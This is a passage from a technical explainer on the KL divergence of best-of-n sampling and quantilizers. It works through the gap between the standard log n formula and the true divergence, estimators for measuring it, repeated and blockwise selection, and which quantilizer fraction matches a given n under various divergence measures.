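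One of the examples in the paper is a model with three outcomes, whose base probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. The values of F are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. Best-of-2 therefore returns the worst outcome with probability 0.3² = 0.09, the middle one with probability 0.9² − 0.3² = 0.72, and the best with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The density ratios are 0.3, 1.2 and 1.9, so

KL = 0.09 × log 0.3 + 0.72 × log 1.2 + 0.19 × log 1.9 = 0.145 nats.

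The formula gives 0.193 for n = 2.

### Why grouping ranks lowers the divergence

We can lay the answers end to end on a line from 0 to 1, worst first, each with a length equal to its base probability. Each answer then covers the stretch from its F⁻ to its F. To draw from the base distribution, we can pick a random point on the line and return the answer that covers it. For best-of-n, we pick n random points and return the answer that covers the rightmost one.

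The formula gives the KL divergence for the exact position of the rightmost point. The answer shows only which stretch the point fell in, not where in the stretch it fell. Throwing away information can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the KL divergence for the answers is at most the formula's value, by the data-processing inequality.

The inequality is also easy to prove directly. At rank u the density ratio is r = n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence on the rank scale is the average of r × log r over the whole line. An answer's density ratio is the average of r over its stretch. Because the graph of r × log r curves upward, applying this function to the average of r gives a smaller result than averaging r × log r over the same stretch.

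For example, suppose r is 0.5 on one half of a stretch and 1.5 on the other. The values of r × log r are −0.347 and 0.608, which average 0.131. If we merge the halves, r is 1 and r × log r is 0. A fair coin under best-of-2, where heads scores 1 and tails 0, has a ratio of 0.5 for tails and 1.5 for heads. If we recorded only that the coin landed, and not which way, the KL would fall from 0.131 to 0.

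The proof also gives the exact size of the loss:

formula − true KL = sum over answers of (F^n − (F⁻)^n) × D,

where D is the KL divergence, within one answer's stretch, between the position of the winning point and a uniformly random position. Beirami and colleagues also give each term in closed form. If an answer has base probability p and wins with probability W, its term is

W × (log(np/W) − (n−1)/n) + (n−1) × F^n × log F − (n−1) × (F⁻)^n × log F⁻,

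where the last product counts as 0 for the worst answer, whose F⁻ is 0.

When n is at least 2, the winning point tends to fall towards the right of its stretch, so every term is positive. The formula is therefore never exact for a finite set of answers.

For the fair coin at n = 2, the formula exceeds the true KL by 0.193 − 0.131 = 0.062 nats. Tails wins with probability 1/4, when both points land in the lower half. The higher point is then distributed within that half as a best-of-2 winner is on the full line, so D is 0.193 and tails contributes 1/4 × 0.193 = 0.048 nats to the gap. Heads wins with probability 3/4, and its D is only 0.019, so it contributes the remaining 0.014 nats.

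### The fair coin as n grows

Best-of-n returns tails only if all n flips are tails, which has probability 2^(−n). The KL divergence is

log 2 − h(2^(−n)), where h(x) = −x log x − (1−x) log(1−x).

The function h is the binary entropy. h(x) measures how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is when "yes" has probability x, and it falls to zero as either answer becomes impossible.

| n | True KL for the coin | Formula |
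|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.668 | 1.204 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 0.693 | 3.175 |

At n = 16, the rule returns tails on average once in 65,536 attempts. More flips can hardly change the output distribution, so the true KL stays just below its upper bound of log 2, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

The same thing happens for any model whose best answer has a positive base probability ε. As n grows, best-of-n returns that answer almost every time, and its KL divergence climbs towards log(1/ε) but never passes it. Since the formula is close to log n − 1 for large n, the gap is eventually about

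(log n − 1) − log(1/ε) = log(nε) − 1.

Beirami and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap that grows like log(nε) when nε is large. If a model gives its best answer 30% of the time, then nε is 19.2 at n = 64. The formula gives 3.17 nats and the true KL divergence is 1.20, so the gap is 1.97.

### When is the formula accurate?

An upper limit on the gap is more useful to someone who wants to rely on the formula. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most

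2n(n−1) × (sum of the squared base probabilities of all answers).

The sum of squares is the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n draws, so the limit is four times the expected number of matching pairs. The sum of squares is at most δ, the highest probability of any single answer. This is why the condition requires n²δ to be far below 1.

This condition is sufficient but far stricter than necessary. The running example of 1,000 equally likely answers has a sum of squares of 0.001. At n = 100, the limit on the gap is 2 × 100 × 99 × 0.001 = 19.8 nats, which is useless, since the formula itself gives only 3.6. Calculating the KL directly shows how accurate the formula really is:

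| n | True KL, 1,000 equally likely answers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.87 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 6.91 | 8.21 |
| 100,000 | 6.91 | 10.51 |

The difference in the first row is mostly rounding, since the actual gap is about 0.0004 nats. The formula is still within 0.05 nats of the true KL at n = 1,000, even though the draws contain hundreds of repeats. It becomes a poor estimate once n is well above the number of answers. Beirami and colleagues plot the same pattern for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely outcomes, and the KL levels off when n is close to the number of outcomes.

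A step in their proof leads to a better limit. For an answer covering the ranks from a to b, they show that D is at most (n−1)(b−a)/b, provided that a is at least half of b. They then replace the answer's chance of winning with something larger, which simplifies the algebra but loses accuracy. We can keep the chance of winning and add up the terms:

- Each b − a is at most δ, so the total is at most (n−1)δ times the average of 1/b over the winners.
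- The winning rank u is never above b, so this average is at most the average of 1/u, which is n/(n−1).
- The product is nδ.

Answers with a < b/2 all lie in the lowest 2δ of the ranks. Best-of-n picks one of them with probability at most (2δ)^n, so they add almost nothing to the gap when δ is small. The gap is therefore at most about nδ.

The improvement matters for large n. With 60,000 samples and no answer more probable than one in a million, the original condition is far from being met, but nδ is only 0.06, so the formula's value of 10.0 nats is at most about 0.06 nats too high.

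This supports Gui and colleagues, who treat the score as continuous. In a footnote replying to Beirami and colleagues, they say that a language model has so many possible responses, each so improbable, that the KL divergence almost reaches its upper bound. They add that they mean prompts with diverse responses and no dominant one. That assumption is reasonable for an essay or a long summary, but not for a question with a short factual answer, which a good model may give in the same words most of the time.

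The formula also overestimates the KL divergence by much more when a common answer scores well. Suppose a model refuses a request in identical words 40% of the time, and its other answers are all rare. If the refusal has the lowest score, best-of-20 returns it with probability 0.4^20, or about one in 90 million, and the formula's value of 2.05 nats is almost exact. If the refusal has the highest score, best-of-20 nearly always returns it, and the true KL is about log(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats.

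### Plateaus and jumps

The formula rises smoothly with n, but the true KL need not. Beirami and colleagues constructed an example with five outcomes in which the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. They report that the KL levels off early and stays almost flat until n is near 10,000, when the draws start to include the best outcome. The probabilities they give are enough to calculate some values:

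| n | Chance of returning the best outcome | True KL | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.41 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.82 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 5.67 | 8.21 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.21 | 10.51 |

At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best outcome, which has a base probability of almost 1/4, so the KL is close to log 4, or 1.39. Increasing n further changes the KL little until there is a fair chance that the draws include the rare best outcome. The KL then climbs towards log 10,000, or 9.21.

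Their other example has 200 outcomes. The best has a probability of one in 100,000, the second best one in 1,000 and the third best one in 10. As n grows, the KL divergence levels off at roughly log 10 = 2.3 nats, rises near n = 1,000 to about log 1,000 = 6.9, and rises again near n = 100,000 to its final level of log 100,000 = 11.5.

Beirami and colleagues say they cherry-picked these distributions, and a real model's answers would rarely follow such a pattern. The examples still matter to anyone who uses the formula to decide whether to raise n, because it limits the total KL but not the increase from one n to another. In the five-outcome example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 draws should add 2.30 nats according to the formula, but it actually adds 3.86. A developer who saw little change between 10 and 1,000 draws could be surprised by that increase.

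### Tied scores and continuous outcomes

The theorem assumes no ties, but pass/fail tests and ratings out of ten produce many. If best-of-n breaks ties by picking one of the top-scoring draws at random, answers with the same score keep their relative base probabilities, so the KL depends only on how the probability of each score changes. A tie therefore merges several answers into one longer interval of the rank scale, which lowers the KL further.

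Take a maths problem that the base model solves 5% of the time, with a score of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. Best-of-20 solves it with probability 1 − 0.95^20 = 64.2%, so

KL = 0.642 × log(0.642/0.05) + 0.358 × log(0.358/0.95) = 1.29 nats.

The formula gives 2.05, and the difference remains even if the model never writes the same solution twice. If the developer instead breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as preferring the solution that comes first alphabetically, the rule acts as a finer score with no ties. The KL is then higher, but the original theorem applies and the formula is still an upper bound.

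In June 2024, Mroueh considered the assumption of distinct scores too strong to be realistic and replaced it with a weaker one. It requires a single random procedure that turns the scores of ordinary draws into answers from the base distribution, and the scores of best-of-n winners into answers from the best-of-n distribution. Random tie-breaking satisfies this assumption because the procedure can draw from the base answers with the given score.

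The proof then uses the data-processing inequality twice, first to go from continuous waiting times to scores and then to go from scores to answers. Neither step can raise the KL, so the bound holds whether the outcomes are finite in number or continuous. The bound therefore covers diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps and whose outputs are continuous in theory. Mroueh also proves that the bound is exact when there are infinitely many outcomes, each with a different score, and the distribution of scores is continuous with no gaps.

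The same reasoning gives upper bounds on other measures of the distance between distributions, such as total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. Mroueh shows that the total variation between the best-of-n distribution and the original is at most (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)), which is 0.81 at n = 20. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) later extended the KL analysis to a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random, with better odds for higher scores. Its upper bound on the KL depends on both n and how strongly the odds favour high scores.

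### Averages over many prompts

Researchers usually report one KL value for a set of prompts. The bound holds for each prompt and depends only on n, so it also holds for the average, as Beirami and colleagues point out. But the average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose that for half the prompts the best answer has a base probability of 30%, and for the other half every answer is very rare. At n = 64, the true KL is 1.20 nats for the first half and 3.17 for the second. The average is 2.19, while the formula gives 3.17 for every prompt.

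### What the correction changes in published results

On the usual plots of score or win rate against KL, a method looks better if it scores higher at the same KL. If the formula is wrong for best-of-n, it overstates the KL and makes the method look worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues conclude that published curves based on the formula were conservative, because the real trade-off is at least as good as the plotted one. Comparisons with reinforcement learning could therefore have been slightly unfair to best-of-n, since researchers estimated the KL of trained models from samples.

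For most of these curves the correction is probably small, because the models were writing summaries or long answers. If no summary has a probability above one in 10,000, the best-of-64 result is at most about 0.006 nats too far to the right. The error could be larger at low sampling temperatures, which make the most likely summaries more probable. The correction matters most for short answers and for scores with many ties.

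An upper bound is enough for a developer who needs to keep a model close to a trusted base. If the limit on KL divergence is 3 nats, best-of-50 is sure to comply, because the formula gives 2.93 nats and the true value cannot be higher. An upper bound is also enough for some proofs. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* sets n to e raised to a given KL limit, which keeps best-of-n within that limit because its KL is at most log n.

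The error matters more when someone uses the formula to find the n needed to reach a given KL. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a figure of about 60,000 samples for 10 nats, which is a minimum. If the best answer to a prompt has a base probability above e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, best-of-n cannot reach 10 nats on that prompt, however many samples it uses.

### The same argument for quantilizers

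We can also describe a quantilizer as picking a random point from the top fraction q of the line and returning the answer that covers it. The KL divergence for the point's position is exactly log(1/q), and going from the position to the answer cannot increase it. So log(1/q) is an upper bound on the quantilizer's KL for any base distribution, just as log n − (n−1)/n is for best-of-n.

The quantilizer's density ratio is constant on each side of the cut, so merging ranks lowers its KL only if the cut falls inside an answer's stretch. That answer then accounts for the whole gap between the formula and the actual KL, which is why a 0.6-quantilizer's KL on the fair coin is 0.243 instead of 0.511. Under best-of-n, the ratio rises along the whole line, so every answer contributes to the gap. For 1,000 equally likely answers, log(1/q) is exact at q = 0.05, while the best-of-20 formula is too high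 by about 0.00002 nats.

When one answer dominates the top of the ranking, both formulas can be far too high. On the fair coin, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 and best-of-1,000 are practically the same rule. Both have a KL of 0.693 nats, but their formulas give 6.91 and 5.91.

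## How can the actual divergence be measured, including when selection is repeated?

Developers can estimate a retrained model's KL divergence from its base model by sampling the retrained model's answers, because each answer's probability under both models is easy to compute. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

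For best-of-n, only an answer's base probability is easy to compute. Its probability under best-of-n is F^n − (F⁻)^n, where F is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than the answer and F⁻ is the share that scores strictly lower. Finding F exactly would mean scoring every possible answer, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens. F can be estimated from a sample, but small errors matter when n is large. At n = 1,000, mistaking an F of 0.998 for 0.999 changes the log of the density ratio by about one nat.

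### An estimate from the returned answer

Beirami and colleagues avoid the rank altogether. They estimate the KL from ε, the base probability of the answer that best-of-n returned.

Their simpler version uses the fact that an answer has to be drawn at least once to win, which happens with probability 1 − (1−ε)^n. Its density ratio is therefore at most that probability divided by ε. The estimate is the log of this limit:

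log((1 − (1−ε)^n)/ε).

The estimate's average over the winners is never below the true KL. But when answers are very rare, the estimate approaches log n, which is almost one nat too high for large n, because it is calculated as if every winner had the highest rank.

The estimator they recommend removes most of that excess:

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)^n × (log n + (n−1) × log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n) + (1 − (1−ε)^n) × log((1 − (1−ε)^n)/ε).

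The formula d_n(ε) gives the exact KL for a hypothetical base distribution in which the returned answer has the highest score and the outcomes below it form a continuum. Its last product is the top answer's contribution, and the rest comes from the continuum. d_n(ε) is almost equal to log n − (n−1)/n if ε is tiny, and close to log(1/ε) if n is so large that the top answer is nearly always selected.

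For the fair coin at n = 4, both outcomes have ε = 0.5, so every run gives the same estimate. Here (1−ε)^n is 1/16, and

d_4(0.5) = 1/16 × (1.386 − 2.079 − 0.750) + 15/16 × log 1.875 = −0.090 + 0.589 = 0.499 nats.

The true KL is 0.459. The simpler version gives log 1.875 = 0.629, only slightly closer than the formula's 0.636. d_4 is still off by 0.040 because it treats tails as a continuum rather than a single outcome.

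Beirami and colleagues prove that d_n(ε) is always between zero and the formula's value, and that it is an upper bound on the true KL if ε is the base probability of the highest-scoring answer. A developer usually doesn't know which answer that is, so the estimator uses the returned answer's base probability. The researchers conjecture that the estimator's average over returned answers is still at least the true KL. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but it is unproven, so someone who has to guarantee a limit on KL should still use the formula.

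### How noisy is the estimate?

A single estimate can be far off. In the earlier five-outcome example, whose best outcome has a base probability of one in 10,000, best-of-10,000 returns that outcome 63% of the time, and d_n is then 8.18 nats. Otherwise it almost always returns the second best, and d_n is 1.39. The average is 5.68, close to the true KL of 5.67, but no single run gives a value near either. Single estimates have a standard deviation of about 3.3 nats, so reducing the standard error of their average to 0.1 would take nearly 1,100 runs of 10,000 draws each.

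Since d_n lies between 0 and the formula, its standard deviation is at most log n. Averaging M independent runs divides the standard deviation by √M, so this bound guarantees a standard deviation of at most δ after (log n/δ)² runs, or about 4,800 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. Beirami and colleagues infer that on the order of log n × log(1/δ) runs are enough, but that doesn't follow from the bound. They also suggest reusing the individual draws from all the runs to estimate the variance, which should give a better guarantee.

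Tied scores cause a different error, which averaging cannot remove. In the pass/fail maths problem that a model solves 5% of the time, if the model never writes the same solution twice, every ε is tiny and the estimator returns the formula's 2.05 nats for best-of-20. The true KL with random tie-breaking is 1.29 nats. Defining ε as the base probability of the score instead of the answer corrects most of this error. A correct solution then has an ε of 0.05 and an estimate of 2.02 nats, while a wrong one has an ε of 0.95 and an estimate of 0.05 nats. The average over the winners is 1.31 nats, close to the true value.

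### Tests on a language model

Beirami and colleagues tried the estimator on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with four prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The model had to turn a sentence into a yes/no question, describe what a computer motherboard does, name the capital of France and give three tips for staying healthy. The researchers sampled answers at temperature 1 and used two artificial scores. One was the log of the answer's probability under the model, which favours its most typical answers, and the other was the negative of the answer's length, which favours short ones.

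For the two prompts with little variety in their answers, including "What is the capital of France?", the formula already greatly overestimated the divergence at n of about 20, while the estimator gave considerably lower values. The formula and the estimator should nearly agree for open-ended prompts, where every answer is rare. The length score produced similar patterns.

They also ran both scores on four prompts for translation into German and French. Two contained the sentence "I want to buy bread", and two contained the abstract of their own paper. A short sentence has few natural translations, so one can be very probable, but two translations of a long abstract will rarely match word for word.

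These tests show that the formula can fail on an ordinary question, but not how often it does. Beirami and colleagues call the Alpaca prompts cherry-picked, and each test uses only four prompts. They judged the estimator partly by how close it came to the upper bound that uses the highest-scoring answer, and they estimated that answer's probability from 100 samples. The scores also tend to produce large corrections to the formula. Ranking answers by their own probability puts the most common answer at the top, which is where a common answer makes the formula most inaccurate. A reward model might rank a rarer answer highest. The length score gives many answers the same value, although the theory assumes no ties.

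### Counting the draws of a threshold rule

A threshold rule's KL, log(1/w), depends on the share w of draws that pass, which is usually unknown. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the rule needed M draws, then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1)

is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average is exactly the true KL. If the first draw passes, the estimate is 0.

To see why, note that the term 1/j appears in the sum only if the first j draws all fail, which has probability (1−w)^j. The average of the estimate is therefore

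(1−w) + (1−w)²/2 + (1−w)³/3 + …,

which is the standard series for −log(1 − (1−w)), or log(1/w).

This method works without access to the model's probabilities, and ties do no harm. It is also less noisy than the best-of-n estimator can be. Its variance is the sum of (1−w)^j/j² over all j, which is below π²/6 for any threshold, so its standard deviation is below 1.29 nats. Averaging about 165 runs is enough to reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 nats.

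The method is most useful for averaging over prompts, because one run per prompt is enough. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 1 in 2, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 1 in 1,000. The average KL is (0.69 + 6.91)/2 = 3.80 nats, and the estimates average to this value. Taking the log of the mean number of draws per prompt would instead give log 501 = 6.22, because the hard prompts account for nearly all the draws.

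### Selecting at every step

So far, each rule has been applied once, to complete outcomes. An agent might instead apply a quantilizer to each action, or a language model might select each sentence before writing the next. The KL divergence then adds up over the sequence.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, given what came before. Its density ratio is therefore the product of the ratios at each step, and the log of a product is the sum of the logs. The KL for the whole sequence is the sum of the average KL at each step, where the average is over the histories that the new rule produces. After T steps, a quantilizer that never has to split an option has a KL of

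T × log(1/q),

and best-of-n has a KL of at most T × (log n − (n−1)/n).

Take 20 steps, with q = 1/2 for the quantilizer and n = 2 for best-of-n:

| Rule applied at each of 20 steps | KL per step | Total KL | Largest density ratio allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1/2 | 0.693 | 13.9 | 2^20, about 1 million |
| Best-of-2 | at most 0.193 | at most 3.9 | 2^20, about 1 million |

Each rule looks mild at any one step, but a sequence that had a one-in-a-million chance under the base could become the usual result. For a single best-of-n choice among complete sequences to have a KL of 3.9 nats, n would have to be about 128, and no sequence could become more than about 128 times as likely as under the base. Best-of-2 at every step can have the same KL with a limit about 8,000 times higher.

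Repeated selection also needs far fewer samples, so the compute spent on sampling no longer limits how far the output can move from the base. To reach 13.9 nats, a threshold rule applied once to complete sequences would need about a million of them on average, while a rule applied at each of 20 steps with a pass rate of one half needs about 40 single-step draws.

To keep the total divergence over 20 steps at 3.00 nats, the same as for a single 5% quantilizer, a designer would have to set q to 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.86, at each step. The agent would then discard only the worst 14% of its options each time. Even best-of-2 could exceed 3.00 nats in total if used at all 20 steps.

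### Choosing the best block

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces a version of best-of-n that works on blocks of text. The model writes n possible continuations of a fixed length, such as 32 tokens. A second model, called a prefix scorer, predicts how good the finished answer would be with each continuation. The method keeps the continuation with the best prediction and repeats the process from there until the answer is complete.

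A user can start reading after the first block instead of waiting for n full answers. The method can also reach high scores with a smaller n, since the selections build on one another. The KL is at most

(expected number of blocks) × (log n − (n−1)/n),

where the expectation is over the answers that the method produces, and a partial block counts as a whole one. Beirami and colleagues prove this by applying their upper bound to each block and adding the results.

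In an experiment with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, Mudgal and colleagues rewarded replies only for their length. Blockwise best-of-6 produced about the same length and KL as ordinary best-of-50. The formula gives 2.93 nats for best-of-50 and 0.96 nats for each block of best-of-6, so about three blocks per reply would account for the match.

The method did less well when quality was harder to predict. It improved the helpfulness and harmlessness of replies and the quality of summaries, but did worse than ordinary best-of-n at the same KL on both tasks. The prefix scorer may be part of the reason, since it matched human preferences between complete replies 63% of the time on test data, compared with 71% for the reward model that scores finished replies.

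Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL. Some of that difference could arise because Mudgal and colleagues used the upper bound in place of the actual KL. A short block is more likely than a long one to have a very probable continuation, and the formula then overestimates the KL. For example, with one-token blocks, if the best-scoring next token already has a probability of 90%, best-of-4 has a KL of about 0.10 nats at that step, but the formula gives 0.64.

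*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of bound, on the grounds that the KL of blockwise methods is not straightforward to evaluate. With 16-token blocks, the bound rises from 2.87 nats at n = 2 to 9.43 at n = 4, 18.11 at n = 8 and 27.73 at n = 16. Dividing each bound by the formula for a single selection, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives an average of about 15 blocks per answer. Ordinary best-of-16 has a KL of at most 1.84 nats, and reaching 27.73 nats by choosing among complete answers would take about three trillion samples.

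The true values could be much lower. A developer could get a closer estimate by computing d_n for each block, with ε as the probability of the chosen block given the text before it, and adding the results. The total would never exceed the usual bound for that answer. If the conjecture about d_n is right, the average total would also be at least the true KL.

### Selecting again from the winners

When selection is repeated on complete answers, the KL of each round does not always sum to the total KL. Running best-of-2 on the winners of best-of-2 is the same as best-of-4, which has a KL of 0.636 nats for a continuous score, but adding the KL of the two rounds gives 0.386. The sum leaves out part of the change because the second round favours answers that the first had already made more likely.

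For quantilizers, adding the KL divergences of successive rounds gives the correct total. For example, keeping the top half of the top half is the same as keeping the top quarter, and log 4 is twice log 2. The sum is correct because the first round gives every surviving outcome the same density ratio.

Mudgal and colleagues combined blockwise selection with a model already trained on preference comparisons. They put the total KL at about 5 nats, with 2.5 from the training and 2.5 from blockwise best-of-8. If training and selection favour the same answers, as seems likely given their shared purpose, the actual KL from the original model could be larger than this sum.

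### Single steps or whole plans?

According to MIRI's summary, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games". A designer can quantilize each move or the whole plan, and both choices have drawbacks.

Quantilizing the whole plan keeps the largest density ratio at 1/q, however long the plan is, but can allow very little improvement over the base. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, and the base succeeds at each one half the time. The top 5% of whole plans succeed at about 60 steps on average. A 50% quantilizer applied to each step succeeds at all 100, but its KL divergence from the base is 69.3 nats, compared with at most 3.0 for quantilizing the whole plan.

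Whether the larger KL is acceptable depends on how harm arises. If each step does its own harm and no step affects the others, quantilizing each step at 50% at most doubles the expected total harm, however many steps there are. But if harm requires a particular combination of choices across steps, the upper bound on its probability doubles with every step.

Carey takes the whole-plan approach: in tasks with many steps, the "actions" to be ranked are complete policies (rules for what to do in every situation). The experiments therefore ranked human demonstrations by their score over a whole episode. But the neural networks then learned to imitate the selected demonstrations one move at a time, so small errors could add up. If a network's choices differed from the ideal quantilizer's by an average of 0.01 nats per move, the KL between them would reach 10 nats after 1,000 moves.

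A designer can also limit how much more often the agent visits any one state than the base policy would. This suits cases where the harm depends on the state the agent is in, even if its earlier moves affect which states it reaches. If the designer knows all the states and the probabilities of moving between them, an algorithm can find in reasonable time the policy with the best guaranteed result. That policy generally isn't equivalent to sampling from a top fraction of plans, so log(1/q) doesn't give its KL divergence.

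## Which q corresponds to a given n?

The q that corresponds to a given n depends on which measure of difference from the base distribution is matched. For best-of-100 sampling with a continuous score, q is 1% when matching the largest density ratio, 2.7% when matching the KL divergence, and 5.5% when matching the total variation distance.

The same problem arises in evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly choosing good ones as parents. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes tournament selection, which picks t candidates at random and keeps the best. This is best-of-t with the population as the base distribution. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) describes truncation selection, which picks with equal probability from the best fraction T of the population.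 This is a quantilizer with q = T. Anyone who switches from tournament to truncation selection has to decide which T should replace t.

### Matching KL, the largest ratio or the typical rank

To match the KL divergences for a continuous score, we set log(1/q) equal to log n − (n−1)/n and solve for q:

q = e^((n−1)/n)/n.

For n = 100, q is e^0.99/100, or 2.69%. The exponent is close to 1 when n is large, so q is about e/n. For single choices, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* also matches KL when it compares best-of-n with an exponential tilt. The tilt multiplies each outcome's base probability by the exponential of a constant times its score, then rescales.

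The largest density ratio is 1/q for the quantilizer and n for best-of-n, so matching these ratios gives q = 1/n. Matching the average number of draws also gives q = 1/n, since a threshold rule needs 1/q draws on average. OpenAI describes best-of-n as doing something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution, which agrees with these two criteria but gives a smaller q than the other criteria do.

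The quantilizer's ranks are uniform between 1 − q and 1, so their mean is 1 − q/2. For best-of-n, the mean rank equals the probability of beating an ordinary draw from the base. This is n/(n+1), by an argument that Beirami and colleagues use for win rates. If we draw n + 1 outcomes from the base and give all but one to best-of-n, the remaining draw is the highest with probability 1/(n+1), and otherwise best-of-n beats it. Setting the two mean ranks equal gives q = 2/(n+1), or 1.98% for n = 100.

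Matching the median gives a smaller q. The quantilizer's median rank is also 1 − q/2. The median rank of a best-of-n winner is the u for which u^n = 1/2, or 2^(−1/n), so

q = 2(1 − 2^(−1/n)),

which is 1.38% for n = 100. Best-of-n occasionally returns an outcome well below its usual range. These outcomes lower the mean more than the median, so a quantilizer can match the mean with a larger q.

### Matching other measures of distance

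Mroueh derives best-of-n's values for several other measures of how far one distribution is from another. The quantilizer's values are easy to work out because its density ratio r is 1/q on a fraction q of the base distribution and 0 on the rest.

**Chi-squared divergence** is the average of (r − 1)² over the base distribution. It is 1/q − 1 for the quantilizer and (n−1)²/(2n−1) for best-of-n. Setting them equal gives q = (2n−1)/n², or 1.99% for n = 100.

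**Squared Hellinger distance** is the average of (1 − √r)² over the base distribution, where r is the ratio of the new probability density to the base density. It is 2 − 2√q for the quantilizer and 2 − 4√n/(n+1) for best-of-n. The two are equal when q = 4n/(n+1)², which is 3.92% for n = 100.

**Total variation**, the largest change in any event's probability, is 1 − q for the quantilizer, because the probability of a rank above the cut rises from q to 1. For best-of-n, the probability that changes most is that of a rank above n^(−1/(n−1)), the point where the density ratio equals 1. For n = 100, this point is 0.9545, and the probability of a higher rank rises from 4.5% to 99.0%. The total variation is therefore 0.945, which a quantilizer matches at q = 5.5%.

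Total variation also determines how well someone can guess which of two distributions produced an outcome, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an answer comes from the base or from best-of-100. Someone who knows the answer's rank and guesses as well as possible will be right about 97% of the time. Replacing best-of-100 with a 5.5% quantilizer would give the same success rate.

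**KL in the reverse direction** has no match, since it is finite for best-of-n but infinite for every quantilizer with q below 1.

The last column of this table gives the whole number n that comes closest to matching a 5% quantilizer.

| What the two rules share | Matching q | q for best-of-100 | n for a 5% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)) × (n−1)/n | 5.50% | 112 |
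| Squared Hellinger distance | 4n/(n+1)² | 3.92% | 78 |
| KL divergence | e^((n−1)/n)/n | 2.69% | 53 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (2n−1)/n² | 1.99% | 39 |
| Mean rank | 2/(n+1) | 1.98% | 39 |
| Median rank | 2(1 − 2^(−1/n)) | 1.38% | 27 |
| Largest density ratio | 1/n | 1.00% | 20 |
| Reverse KL | none | none | none |

The running example pairs a 5% quantilizer with best-of-20, which has the same largest density ratio but a different KL. Best-of-53 has the same KL as the 5% quantilizer, and best-of-20 has the same KL as a 12.9% quantilizer.

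For large n, most of the matching values of q are close to a constant divided by n. The constant is 4 for Hellinger distance, 2.72 for KL, 2 for chi-squared and mean rank, 1.39 for median rank and 1 for the largest ratio. For total variation, however, the matching q is about (1 + log n)/n. This q is 5.5/n at n = 100 and nearly 15/n at n = 1,000,000.

These approximations are poor for small n, and even the order of the matches can change. At n = 2, e/n gives a q above 1, while the exact KL match is q = 82%. The total variation match is q = 75%, which is now smaller than the KL match.

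Two rules with the same KL can therefore differ in other ways that matter to a designer. Best-of-100 has a slightly higher mean rank than the 2.69% quantilizer (0.990 versus 0.987), but it can multiply the probability of a harmful outcome by as much as 100, compared with 37 for the quantilizer.

### Why the matches differ

Much of the pattern comes from how heavily each measure weights large density ratios. The Rényi divergences, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, make this weight adjustable. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, review the family. Each member has an order α, and for a positive α other than 1 its value is

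D_α = log(average of r^α over the base distribution)/(α − 1).

Raising r to a higher power gives large ratios more influence. At α = 2, a ratio ten times as large counts 100 times as much in the average. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches KL, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the log of the largest density ratio.

For a quantilizer, the average of r^α is q × (1/q)^α = q^(1−α). Taking the log and dividing by α − 1 gives log(1/q), whatever α is. For best-of-n, the average is

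∫₀¹ (n·u^(n−1))^α du = n^α/(α(n−1) + 1),

so, as Mroueh found,

D_α = log(n^α/(α(n−1) + 1))/(α − 1).

For best-of-100, the Rényi divergence is 3.24 nats at order α = 1/2, 3.62 in the limit α → 1 (the KL divergence), 3.92 at order 2 and 4.35 at order 10. It approaches log 100, or 4.61, as α grows. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a divergence of 4.61 nats at every order.

The exponential of D_α is a kind of average of the density ratio over the new rule's draws. It is the geometric mean at order 1, the ordinary mean at order 2, and the maximum at infinite order. A quantilizer returns only outcomes with a ratio of 1/q, so all of these averages equal 1/q. For best-of-100, they are 37.2, 50.3 and 100, so the matching q is 2.69%, 1.99% or 1%, depending on which average is used.

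Matching the chi-squared divergence or the Hellinger distance, two other rows of the table, is also equivalent to matching a Rényi divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + chi-squared divergence), and that the one of order 1/2 depends only on the Hellinger distance. For large n, the q that matches the Rényi divergence of order α is about α^(1/(α−1))/n, which is 4/n at order 1/2 and 2/n at order 2.

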